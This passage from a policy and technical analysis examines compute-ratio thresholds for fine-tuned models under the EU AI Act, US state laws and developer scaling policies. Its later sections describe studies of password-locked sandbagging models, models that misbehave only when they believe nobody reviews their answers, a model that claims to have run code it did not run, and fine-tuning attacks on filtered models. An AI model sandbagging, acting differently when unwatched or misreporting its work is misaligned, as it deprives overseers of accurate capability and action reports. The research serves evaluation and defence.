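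Both measures are closer than compute to what the guidelines mean by a significant change. But they compare scores before and after fine-tuning, which doesn't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or created it. This may not matter for the Commission's purposes, since companies that use the modified model need to know what it can do now.

### Does compute predict the change?

Testing a model thoroughly takes time and money, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider cheaper substitutes. These include the modification's price, its compute, the amount and variety of its data, and how much it changed the model, such as how far the weights moved. Each could be an absolute figure or a fraction of some quantity for the original model.

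They doubt that any single figure will work across all methods. Some fine-tuning methods update only a small set of added weights and can produce a given change with less compute than full fine-tuning. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less numerical precision, needs no training data and almost no compute but can still degrade a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues also stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute might leave a model slightly better at one thing or far worse at many. A threshold that treats both kinds of change alike will be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

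Their answer is an experiment. For each popular method, researchers would:

1. list the figures that describe the alteration, such as compute and number of tokens;
2. vary those figures systematically;
3. apply the alterations to a range of models;
4. measure how far each model's capability profile moves;
5. set a compute threshold only if compute turns out to predict the movement.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this protocol but did not carry it out, so the European Commission's one-third figure has no such evidence behind it. In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects a modification of this size to produce a significant change, but it cites no measurements.

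Even a good result from the protocol might not apply to the cases that worry safety researchers. It would show how much a typical run changes a typical model, but someone trying to add a dangerous ability would choose unusually good data. The s1 experiments showed that such data can achieve far more with the same compute.

### Objections, and the case for simplicity

The most common complaint about the threshold is that it may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially change a model's behaviour and risks, such as the backdoors and edited facts described earlier. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) raises this concern, though it accepts that the threshold may be useful for some fine-tuning.

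In its April draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly. The final guidelines rightly omit this assumption. If a model can already do something dangerous but refuses to, a very short fine-tuning run that removes the refusal changes the risk a great deal without adding any ability.

An AI system's risk can change without further training. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, examines the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Under those rules, the test is whether someone has changed the system in a way that affects its compliance or intended purpose. In one of the paper's examples, a company prompts a general chatbot to rank job applicants' CVs and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it has done no fine-tuning. In another, a routine update to a hospital's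 risk-scoring system makes two other systems that rely on its scores less reliable, although nobody has changed them.

The test for high-risk systems doesn't work directly for general-purpose models, as CERRE explains. A high-risk system is assessed for a stated purpose before its release, so regulators can compare a later version with what the assessment covered. A general-purpose system has no such assessment and no single purpose, so regulators have nothing comparable to measure a change against.

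Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep a compute threshold but add a second step called consequence scanning, a structured review of whether the modification introduces new risks or worsens existing ones. They argue that duties should grow with the extent of a modification and the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. Beyond documentation, they want anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act to count as a manufacturer under EU product liability law, which could make a modifier liable for damage that a defective model causes.

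Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and testing it too, to decide who is responsible for a harmful output. If the original doesn't show the problem under standard test conditions, they think it reasonable to blame the customisation. This inference is weaker if the original could have a latent capability that standard tests miss. The company that fine-tuned the model could then be blamed for an ability that the original developer had put there. Testing the original with a range of prompts, and again after a little fine-tuning on harmless material, would make the comparison fairer.

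The Commission's main reply to these objections is that people have to be able to apply the rule. It concedes in its guidelines that training compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. But a company can usually estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data, without running any tests, and many of the companies that need to check whether they are covered are small. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson also said the 10²³ FLOP criterion should be easy for companies to check.

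This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must write documentation, where a mistake leaves a gap in the paperwork or gives a company some extra work. It is a weaker argument for using compute to decide who must check a model for catastrophic risks, because a mistake there could do far more harm. Hacker and Holweg's second step, a review of consequences, would help, but it requires the kind of open-ended judgement that the Commission was trying to spare small companies. One compromise would be to require the review only when the original model carries systemic risk.

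### American rules

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly used absolute amounts of compute. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. If another developer had fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, the result would have been a new covered model and that developer would have been responsible for it. With less fine-tuning, the result would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it.

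SB 1047's figure of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is close to a third of 10²⁶, so the bill resembles the Commission's April draft, which also used about a third of a fixed threshold. The SB 1047 figure falls as a share of the original compute as models grow, from 30% for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations to 3% for one trained with 10²⁷.

California's later law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This test can give the opposite result from one based on a fraction. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the model becomes a frontier model even though the added compute is only 22% of the original. If the original run took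 10²⁵ operations and the developer adds another 10²⁵, the ratio is 100% but the model is still well below the threshold.

Adding pretraining and fine-tuning compute together avoids having to decide where one ends and the other begins, which helps when a single developer does both. It helps less in deciding how to treat outsiders who fine-tune the model, because any fine-tuning of a model already over 10²⁶ operations leaves the total over 10²⁶. SB 53 deals with this by defining a frontier developer partly by how much compute that developer has used, which seems to exclude a small company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model.

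New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a separate rule for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A model distilled from a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The original clause took the source of the training data into account. Distillation can transfer abilities that took the stronger model a great deal of compute to acquire, and a ratio based only on the new model's own training would leave out that compute.

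SB 1047 would have explicitly made the original developer responsible for small modifications to its model. The EU guidelines set different thresholds but imply a similar position. The Commission justifies giving large modifiers systemic-risk duties by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such modifications will do, which suggests that the provider should consider the smaller ones. The original developer therefore needs to find out what other people could do to its model with limited fine-tuning.

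### A fraction as a test budget

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they were. A model reached the third level if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. An ability counted if the model had it immediately or could gain it for less than 1% of the total training cost through post-training techniques such as fine-tuning, prompting and tools.

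If $500,000 of fine-tuning could make a $50 million model dangerous, the clause put the model in the higher level whether or not the ability was latent. The 1% limit determined how much fine-tuning Anthropic had to consider when checking for dangerous abilities.

Used this way, the fraction limits the compute for a test. The developer fine-tunes its own model for the dangerous task, using up to that fraction of the pretraining compute, and measures how well the model does. If the model still fails, the developer has some reason to think that outsiders with fewer resources would also fail to make it do the task. A failed test is evidence about what people can achieve with a given effort, but it doesn't prove that the ability is absent from the weights.

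How large the budget should be depends on who the developer is worried about. To cover attackers who can afford A FLOP of fine-tuning on a model whose original training took P, the budget as a fraction of P has to be at least

$$b = \frac{A}{P}.$$

Suppose the attackers can use up to 10²² FLOP. The developer would need to test with about 3% of the pretraining compute for GPT-3 and 0.01% for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. A flat 1% would be too little for GPT-3, and less than the 1.6% used in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run. For the larger model, 1% is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about three times GPT-3's entire pretraining compute and more than 200,000 times the compute of the s1 run.

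Compute isn't the only thing an attacker needs, and a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If Muennighoff and colleagues had tried only the 1,000 examples chosen for variety alone, they might have concluded that a run of that size couldn't raise the model's score on AIME 2024. A developer who wants reassurance from a failed test must use data at least as good as an attacker could get and try several methods. The model must also respond normally to training, and it might not if it was trying to conceal an ability.

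In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the 1% clause with a requirement that testers consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with the resources they would have, including fine-tuning, expert prompting and software that lets a model work through many steps. At a minimum, testers had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. The new requirement is closer to the quantity A in the formula than to a fixed b, and it covers skill and data as well as compute. It is also harder to check, because an outsider with access to the accounts could verify that a company spent 1% of its training cost on a test, but would have to judge whether the attacker it imagined was realistic.

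Developers have also used compute to decide when to repeat their tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new evaluations whenever effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra compute, much as the compute-equivalent gain does for fine-tuning and other enhancements. The first version of OpenAI's policy set the interval at a twofold increase, and the first version of Google DeepMind's set it at a sixfold increase.

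A trigger like this works well for pretraining, where developers can relate compute to performance, but it is less reliable for fine-tuning. If Davidson and colleagues are right that an enhancement that takes little compute can improve a model as much as a five- or twentyfold increase in training compute, a model could pass through the whole interval between tests in a fine-tuning run that adds little to its total compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore added a second trigger based on time, and tested again after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened this to six months.

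A developer that tested with 1% of its training cost would have learned little about what someone could do with 10% or 20%. The EU's indicative threshold for a modifier to take on duties is higher still, at a third of the original model's training compute. The two smaller Minerva runs, at 21% and 14%, would have fallen between the 1% test and the EU threshold, and each multiplied its model's score on competition mathematics by more than six.

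## What is counted in the ratio and what is left out

Every threshold in the last section assumes that a modification has a single compute ratio. But two people can calculate ratios for the same run that differ by a factor of a thousand, because they disagree about which compute to count in the numerator (the modification) or the denominator (the original training).

### Attempts, reward models and failed runs

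The estimate of 6N operations per token covers training on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate the text first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 with a method called GRPO. The model generates 16 answers to each question, which takes about 2N operations per token. GRPO also penalises the model for straying too far from a reference copy, and running that copy takes another 2N. The update takes 6N, which brings the total to about 10N per token, so counting only the updates leaves out about 40% of the compute.

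DeepSeek also trained two reward models, which score answers that a simple rule can't check. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of responses and the other on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe. Before this work, the company tested its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Its published table of training costs has no separate entry for the reward models or the trial runs.

Trial runs and failed runs do not affect the final weights, so they have no bearing on what the original weights contained. They do matter to someone estimating how much compute it takes to obtain an ability, unless the developer publishes a recipe that lets others avoid the failures. Reward models influence the final weights through the scores they give, and a good one can pass on knowledge that the model in training lacked.

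### The small models trained on R1's outputs

The choice of numerator matters most for distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's training samples, using supervised learning only. The 804,745 samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.31 billion tokens. Each student model made two or three passes over the samples, so it processed between 8.6 and 12.9 billion tokens.

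The smallest student started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. For the denominator, a useful stand-in is an unnamed language model in the European Commission's worked examples, which has 1.54 billion parameters and took 1.66 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 18 trillion tokens. With two passes, the student's ratio is

$$\frac{6 \times (1.54 \times 10^9) \times (8.6 \times 10^9)}{1.66 \times 10^{23}} \approx 0.05\%,$$

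and with three passes it is 0.07%.

The next amount to add is the compute that generated the samples. R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for each token, according to *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026). Generating 4.31 billion tokens therefore took about 2 × 37 billion × 4.31 billion, or 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is roughly three or four times the compute used to train the student. DeepSeek also generated several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only correct ones. If it generated four for each one it kept (a guess for illustration), the figure rises to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

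R1's own training is far larger. DeepSeek reports 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, an earlier version whose outputs helped to train R1, and 41,000 for R1 itself. If its H800 chips match the speed the Commission assumes for an H100 and run at the 50% utilisation in the Commission's examples, the two runs total about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The table adds these items one at a time.

| Compute included | Total FLOP | Ratio for the 1.5B student |
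|---|---|---|
| The student's final run | 0.8–1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.05–0.07% |
| Plus writing the samples DeepSeek kept | 4.0–4.4 × 10²⁰ | about 0.25% |
| Plus writing three discarded samples for each one kept | 1.4 × 10²¹ | about 0.8% |
| Plus a sixth of R1's and R1-Zero's training (one share per student) | 4.4 × 10²² | about 26% |
| Plus all of that training | 2.5 × 10²³ | about 150% |

The last two rows are rough estimates. Chips are often partly idle while a model generates its attempts, and at 10% utilisation the final figure would be about 30% rather than 150%. Some of R1's training also took place after DeepSeek had collected the samples. But the table leaves out the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 started from. If that pretraining used ten trillion tokens, including it would raise the ratio above 1,000%.

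Even published counts can be wrong. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that a later eight-billion-parameter student required 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generating the teacher's samples and 2.9 × 10¹⁹ for training the student, so the teacher appears to account for almost all the compute. But the calculation assumes 600 million tokens for 800,000 samples, about a seventh of the count in DeepSeek's table, and counts all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters instead of only the active ones. With DeepSeek's token count, 37 billion active parameters and two or three training passes, generating the samples takes 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training the student takes 4 to 6 × 10²⁰. The total changes little because the two errors nearly cancel, but the student's training now accounts for more of the compute than the teacher's samples.

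The teacher's share of the numerator also depends on the size of the student. Generating the samples takes the same compute regardless of the student, so counting that compute multiplies the numerator by about four or five for the 1.5-billion-parameter student but increases it by less than 20% for a 32-billion-parameter student.

### Imported ability

R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The training took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or more than five million attempts, and most of that work went into finding which lines of reasoning led to correct answers. The student models did not have to repeat that search, because they were trained on finished solutions with most of the failures already removed.

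A student with a ratio of 0.05% may therefore have had the reasoning ability all along and needed only examples of how to use it, or R1 may have acquired the ability through a large amount of compute and passed it on in the samples. Comparing the student's fine-tuning and pretraining compute still shows that pretraining supplied a great deal, including language and basic mathematics, but it can't show that pretraining also supplied the reasoning ability. In the s1 experiment, switching from Gemini's traces to R1's made a large difference that the student's compute does not reflect.

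Reporting the student's own ratio and stating separately who or what wrote the data tells readers more about what the original weights contained than adding the teacher's training to the numerator. The teacher, R1, could have been trained with the same compute and still have written samples that taught the student nothing new, even though a combined ratio of 150% would suggest that the student learned a great deal.

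The cost of the ability should include everything a newcomer would have to pay for. At 50% utilisation and DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the smallest student's final run would cost roughly $100. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating the samples at $10,000. A newcomer with access to R1 would need to spend little more than that. Without R1, they would have to cover DeepSeek's full $294,000 plus the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

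### How the EU guidelines count

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, or when determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is cumulative compute, which also includes compute used for other work intended to improve the model's capabilities.

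Under the cumulative definition, a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, it counts none of that compute, because developers may be unable to distinguish such data from other public text. Two companies could train identical models on identical samples and report different totals because one generated the samples itself and kept them private.

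Under either definition, developers may leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. They may also leave out reward models, evaluations, and experiments that helped only by informing the staff. The narrower definition seems to apply to the smallest R1 student, because its base model is far below the systemic-risk threshold, so the ratio would be 0.05% to 0.07%. The guidelines' annex on compute doesn't mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. These look like private synthetic data under the cumulative definition, but it is less clear whether they "directly" contribute to updates under the narrower one.

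Leaving out the teacher's training is reasonable for a rule that companies have to apply. A company that buys another model's outputs usually can't find out how much compute trained that model, and if the teacher's training counted, everyone who used R1's outputs would have to include all of R1's training compute. But without the teacher's training, the rule can't be used to detect imported ability, however much compute went into producing it.

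### Which original, and how much of it

The numerator has to include all training done after the model the claim is about. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, as its name suggests, is a mathematical version of a general Qwen model. Suppose its developers made it by training the general model on another trillion tokens. That extra training belongs in the denominator if the claim is that Qwen2.5-Math could already reason, and the ratio stays near 0.05%. It moves to the numerator if the claim is that the general model could already reason, which raises the ratio to about 5.6%.

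DeepSeek's largest student raises the same issue, since it started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) includes a run that starts from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter student. Any ability that run reveals may be latent in the student only because the student was trained on R1's samples. Counting only the student's own past training would also make the denominator too small, because it omits the compute that went into those samples.

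Another option is to count only the pretraining relevant to the skill, which would deal with the growing-denominator objection. If 1% of the 18 trillion tokens were mathematical, the denominator for the smallest R1 student would be 180 billion tokens and the ratio would be 5% to 7%. If only 0.01% contained long, self-correcting reasoning of the kind R1 produces, counting only those tokens would give a ratio of 480% to 720%.

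There is some evidence that relevant pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. The better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Similarly, when a one-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, the versions with longer pretraining scored higher for the same reinforcement learning compute and improved faster.

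In the mathematics experiment, if the models at both ends of that range received the same reinforcement learning, the ratio would be 20 times lower for the model with the longest pretraining, and that model would also gain more. Either latent abilities or faster learning could explain the larger gain. Nobody has a good way to separate relevant text from the rest, either. A novel teaches no algebra directly, but it helps a model learn the language that algebra problems are written in.

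Sometimes the pretraining compute is unpublished. For ordinary full fine-tuning of a dense model, the ratio can still be estimated from the numbers of fine-tuning and pretraining tokens, since the parameter count cancels. If the number of pretraining tokens could be anywhere from 5 to 40 trillion, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of eight. That hardly matters when the ratio is around 0.001%, but when the ratio is near a threshold of one-third, it makes comparing the two almost useless.

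### Three modifications of 20%

Modifications can also add up. Suppose a model goes through three fine-tuning runs, each using 20% of the original training compute.

| Run | Relative to the original model | Relative to the model it starts from | Total added to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 16.7% | 40% |
| Third | 20% | 14.3% | 60% |

No single fine-tuning run exceeds a third of the original compute, but together the runs use 60% of it. If each run's denominator also includes the compute from earlier runs, the later runs have smaller ratios. Three runs that each used exactly one third of this cumulative total would add 137% to the original compute without any of them exceeding the one-third threshold.

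Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the EU guidelines don't say whether one company's modifications over time count together. It advises companies to keep a running total. That would be sensible even if the law didn't require it, since a company could otherwise avoid the threshold by stopping and restarting its training. A running total is harder to justify if three companies each carry out one run. The second company would become a provider because of compute the first company used, perhaps without either knowing the other's figure.

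The total compute across training runs matters more than who did the training when judging whether a capability was latent. If an ability appears only after the third run, the 14.3% ratio helps show whether it was latent after the second. Judging whether it was latent in the original model requires counting all three runs, because the first two may have taught most of it.

### Training only some of the weights

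Full fine-tuning updates every weight, but many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside each chosen weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, less than 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

LoRA trains less than a hundredth as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but it uses only about a third less compute. For a model with N parameters, processing each token still takes 2N operations, and passing gradients back through the frozen layers takes about another 2N. LoRA skips only the step that calculates how the frozen weights should change, so it takes roughly 4N operations per token instead of 6N. If a model learns the same thing from the same text with both methods, the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute is a third lower with LoRA. A model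 can also learn very different amounts from two runs that use almost the same compute.

### Counting trained parameters

Compute depends little on how many parameters a fine-tuning run can change, so some researchers count the parameters instead. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95% of it.

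This measure is useful because it limits how much the run can have added. A hundred parameters stored with 16 bits each hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is about two sentences of text. A course in mathematics can't fit in that space, however good the data or capable the teacher that wrote it. The measure also isn't a ratio, so irrelevant pretraining can't inflate its denominator. It is less helpful for facts and triggers, because 200 bytes is enough to store a false statement about Pierre Curie. Applying it to the R1 students would require repeating their training with most of the weights frozen. If that training failed, it wouldn't show that R1 had taught them something new, because a few random parameters might be a poor way to reach an ability they already had.

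Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a related idea on models with known hidden behaviours. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave (for example, by ignoring obvious dangers) only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review the answers. Each had a control model without the hidden behaviour. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the two groups. They then fine-tuned all ten models on open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only a random fraction of the parameters. When that fraction was 5%, every model with a hidden behaviour learned to show it openly faster than its control.

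The two models differed only at intermediate fractions of trained parameters. With too few, neither learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour. A separate test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adapter produced 64% of the effect of training all of it. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had never found in the model, it produced none of the effect. Runs at different fractions use the same data and number of steps, so their compute is nearly identical. The behaviours differ in how the result changes with the number of trained parameters.

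Kane and colleagues studied behaviours the models were already capable of, so their results concern hidden tendencies more than missing abilities. Their adapters are too large for the 200-byte argument, since 5% of an adapter for a model of this size is probably more than a million parameters. The researchers instead rely on comparison with a control. The best fraction of the adapter varied, and one behaviour, leaving a task half finished, needed 10% to 50%.

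### Counting information and examples

Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length, which measures how much a model learns from its training data that helps it predict new examples. Fine-tuning a model on coin flip results uses as much compute as training it on an equal amount of expert advice. But each new flip is as hard to predict afterwards as before, so the excess description length is about zero. Applied to the R1 students, the measure would show how hard R1's samples were for them to predict, which bears more directly on whether their ability was imported than any count of FLOP does.

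This measure also has problems, one of which is that the result depends on the training method. At a lower learning rate, the model in the earlier example might need 40 examples instead of 20 and score 60 bits instead of about 30, yet end up with the same ability. A student would also accumulate bits while learning R1's style and layout, although Donoway and colleagues expect that kind of learning to show up early in training. An evaluator could easily overlook a rare ability, since a dangerous skill that saves 10 bits on one input in 10,000 adds an average of only a thousandth of a bit per example. The measure also requires a fixed set of answers to learn from, so it doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning.

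The simplest alternative is to count examples. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore abilities they had deliberately hidden. This count helps estimate how much material an outsider would have to collect, and it doesn't depend on the length of pretraining. But training on very few examples can still use a lot of compute. The one-example study ran reinforcement learning on a single problem for up to 2,000 steps, with the model writing new attempts throughout. The count also doesn't reflect what the examples contain or who wrote them, so a thousand solutions from R1 count the same as a thousand from a much weaker model.

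## Experiments in which the capability is known to be hidden or absent

A cut-off on the compute ratio works like the threshold of a medical test. Let r be the smallest ratio at which fine-tuning enables a model to do a task, and let c be the cut-off. The rule is then

$$r \le c \;\Rightarrow\; \text{revealed}, \qquad r > c \;\Rightarrow\; \text{created}.$$

If every fine-tuning run up to the compute limit c fails, the evaluator concludes that the original weights did not support the ability. This rule can misclassify a created ability as revealed, because the model learned it quickly, or a latent ability as absent, because fine-tuning failed to bring it out. Raising c makes the first error more likely and the second less likely. If latent abilities always took less compute to bring out than missing ones take to teach, some value of c would avoid both errors. Researchers can check whether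 this is true only on models they know to have or lack the ability, because they either hid it themselves or kept the model from learning it.

### Abilities locked behind a password

In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities by training models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The training data for such a lock has two parts:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

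Here x is a problem, y_strong is an answer from a capable model and y_weak is an answer from a much weaker one. For programming problems, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which has about one billion, unless the prompt contained the password. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn to respond only to the correct one. The team then tried to restore the good answers without the password, on problems not used in the locking. They knew the weights supported the ability because the password still worked.

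| Task | Problems | Demonstrations needed to restore most of the hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | often one |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | a few, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | a few hundred |

MMLU may have needed so many more examples because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise. On code explanations, the gap probably came from the demonstrations, because it nearly closed when the team instead used answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

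One worked solution can't teach a model competition mathematics, so these runs must have revealed the ability. Other results support this. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. When a single model had locks on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped unlock the other. On two of the four tasks, even a few of the weak model's poor answers raised the score slightly.

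Greenblatt and colleagues do not report the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute, but it can be estimated from their training details. When they had fewer than 256 demonstrations, they repeated the set until the model had processed between 256 and 1,024 examples in total, so a run on one demonstration took about as much compute as a run on a hundred. If each example had 500 tokens (a round number for illustration) and the model's pretraining covered at least 300 billion tokens, the ratio was below 0.0002%. Hardware use gives a looser upper limit of 0.03%, since each supervised run took about one hour on one H100 chip, including evaluation.

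### Where fine-tuning missed the hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where an evaluator can recognise a correct answer but has none to show the model. In expert iteration, they had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. In another method, they had it write two answers to each of 1,100 problems and trained it to prefer the better one, over 12 rounds. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations.

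Reinforcement learning did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solves so few MATH problems that the locked model rarely earned a reward. In an extreme version, the locked models produced random tokens, and reinforcement learning could not find the good behaviour at all. Under the same assumptions as before, these runs used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. An evaluator using only this method could easily have concluded that the ability was absent, although a single good demonstration would often have restored it.

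Supervised fine-tuning can also fail. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested it on versions of Mistral trained to sandbag (perform below their real ability). Some versions had password locks, and the others had undergone circuit breaking, a retraining method that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the base model and for the version that follows instructions.

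| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Targeted changes to attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

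A prompt with five examples did far better than either kind of fine-tuning on the password-locked models. The same prompt did badly on the circuit-broken base model, where fine-tuning did well. Full fine-tuning of the locked base model also gave erratic results, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five trials, so one evaluator could have recovered much of the ability and another almost none. These results look inconsistent with those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who unlocked a Mistral model with a few hundred examples, but the two groups may have used different amounts of data and training.

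Other recent methods don't change the weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes four types of lock, created by prompting, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Changing the models' internal activity while they answered brought out the locked ability in the cases the paper's theory predicted. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), a similar method needed only about 40 pairs of recordings, each with one of the model answering honestly and one of it sandbagging.

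These experiments use no fine-tuning compute, so the ability must have been latent. But the method needs a record of the model answering honestly, and an evaluator who suspects a password lock but doesn't have the password may be unable to get that record.

### Models with and without the relevant pretraining

Jain and colleagues, whose "wrapper" idea came up earlier, had another way of knowing what a model could do. They compiled short programs, such as one that counts how often a letter occurs in a string, directly into the weights of a small transformer. They also trained small models from scratch on strings generated by a formal grammar, and controlled how often the training data required a particular skill.

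They then fine-tuned the models on data that made the skill unnecessary or called for a different one. The models appeared to lose the original skill, but removing a small number of neurons could bring it back, as the wrapper idea predicts.

The most useful comparison for the compute ratio came from control models whose pretraining had not included the skill. When the team trained these models on the original skill, they needed far more training on the same data than the models that were only recovering it. Such controls show roughly how much training it takes to learn the skill from scratch, which is the baseline for the comparative-cost argument.

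Few evaluators could run this control on a large model, because it requires pretraining a second model without the relevant data. Two groups have now done so at moderate scale.

### A model that never read the relevant text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the data, and for the others they first removed documents about areas of biology with potential for misuse. The stricter of their two filters removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

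On a multiple-choice test of the filtered subjects, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. The test excluded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder version, which doesn't show the model the options side by side, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, and guessing would give 25%. Filtering hardly changed general ability. These results suggest the knowledge was absent or nearly so, although the filtered model's score on the first test could reflect some remaining knowledge.

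The team then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the filtered subjects for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The token ratio is

$$\frac{305 \times 10^6}{550 \times 10^9} \approx 0.055\%.$$

The fine-tuning attack took 34 chip-hours, about 0.22% of the roughly 15,600 used for the original training. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods. Those methods had only made the knowledge hard to reach, so recovering it took at most about 0.006% of the pretraining tokens.

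Two other runs help to show that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with ordinary encyclopedia text in place of the papers. Fine-tuning on this text can disrupt whatever suppresses specialised biology knowledge without teaching any. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered, but the filtered models did not improve. The team also trained one filtered model and the unfiltered one on 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions, with biology removed. Both improved by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's low score.

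These controls are more informative than the compute ratio. The encyclopedia run and the run on scientific papers had the same ratio, but only one used text that contained the missing facts. If an ability comes back after training on text that can't teach it, the ability was latent.

### What a 1% cut-off would have said

The attack stopped at 0.055%, so it doesn't directly test a 1% cut-off, which would allow 5.5 billion tokens, about 18 times as many as the attack used. If the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one before that point, the rule would classify its new knowledge as revealed, even though the team had removed the relevant documents before pretraining.

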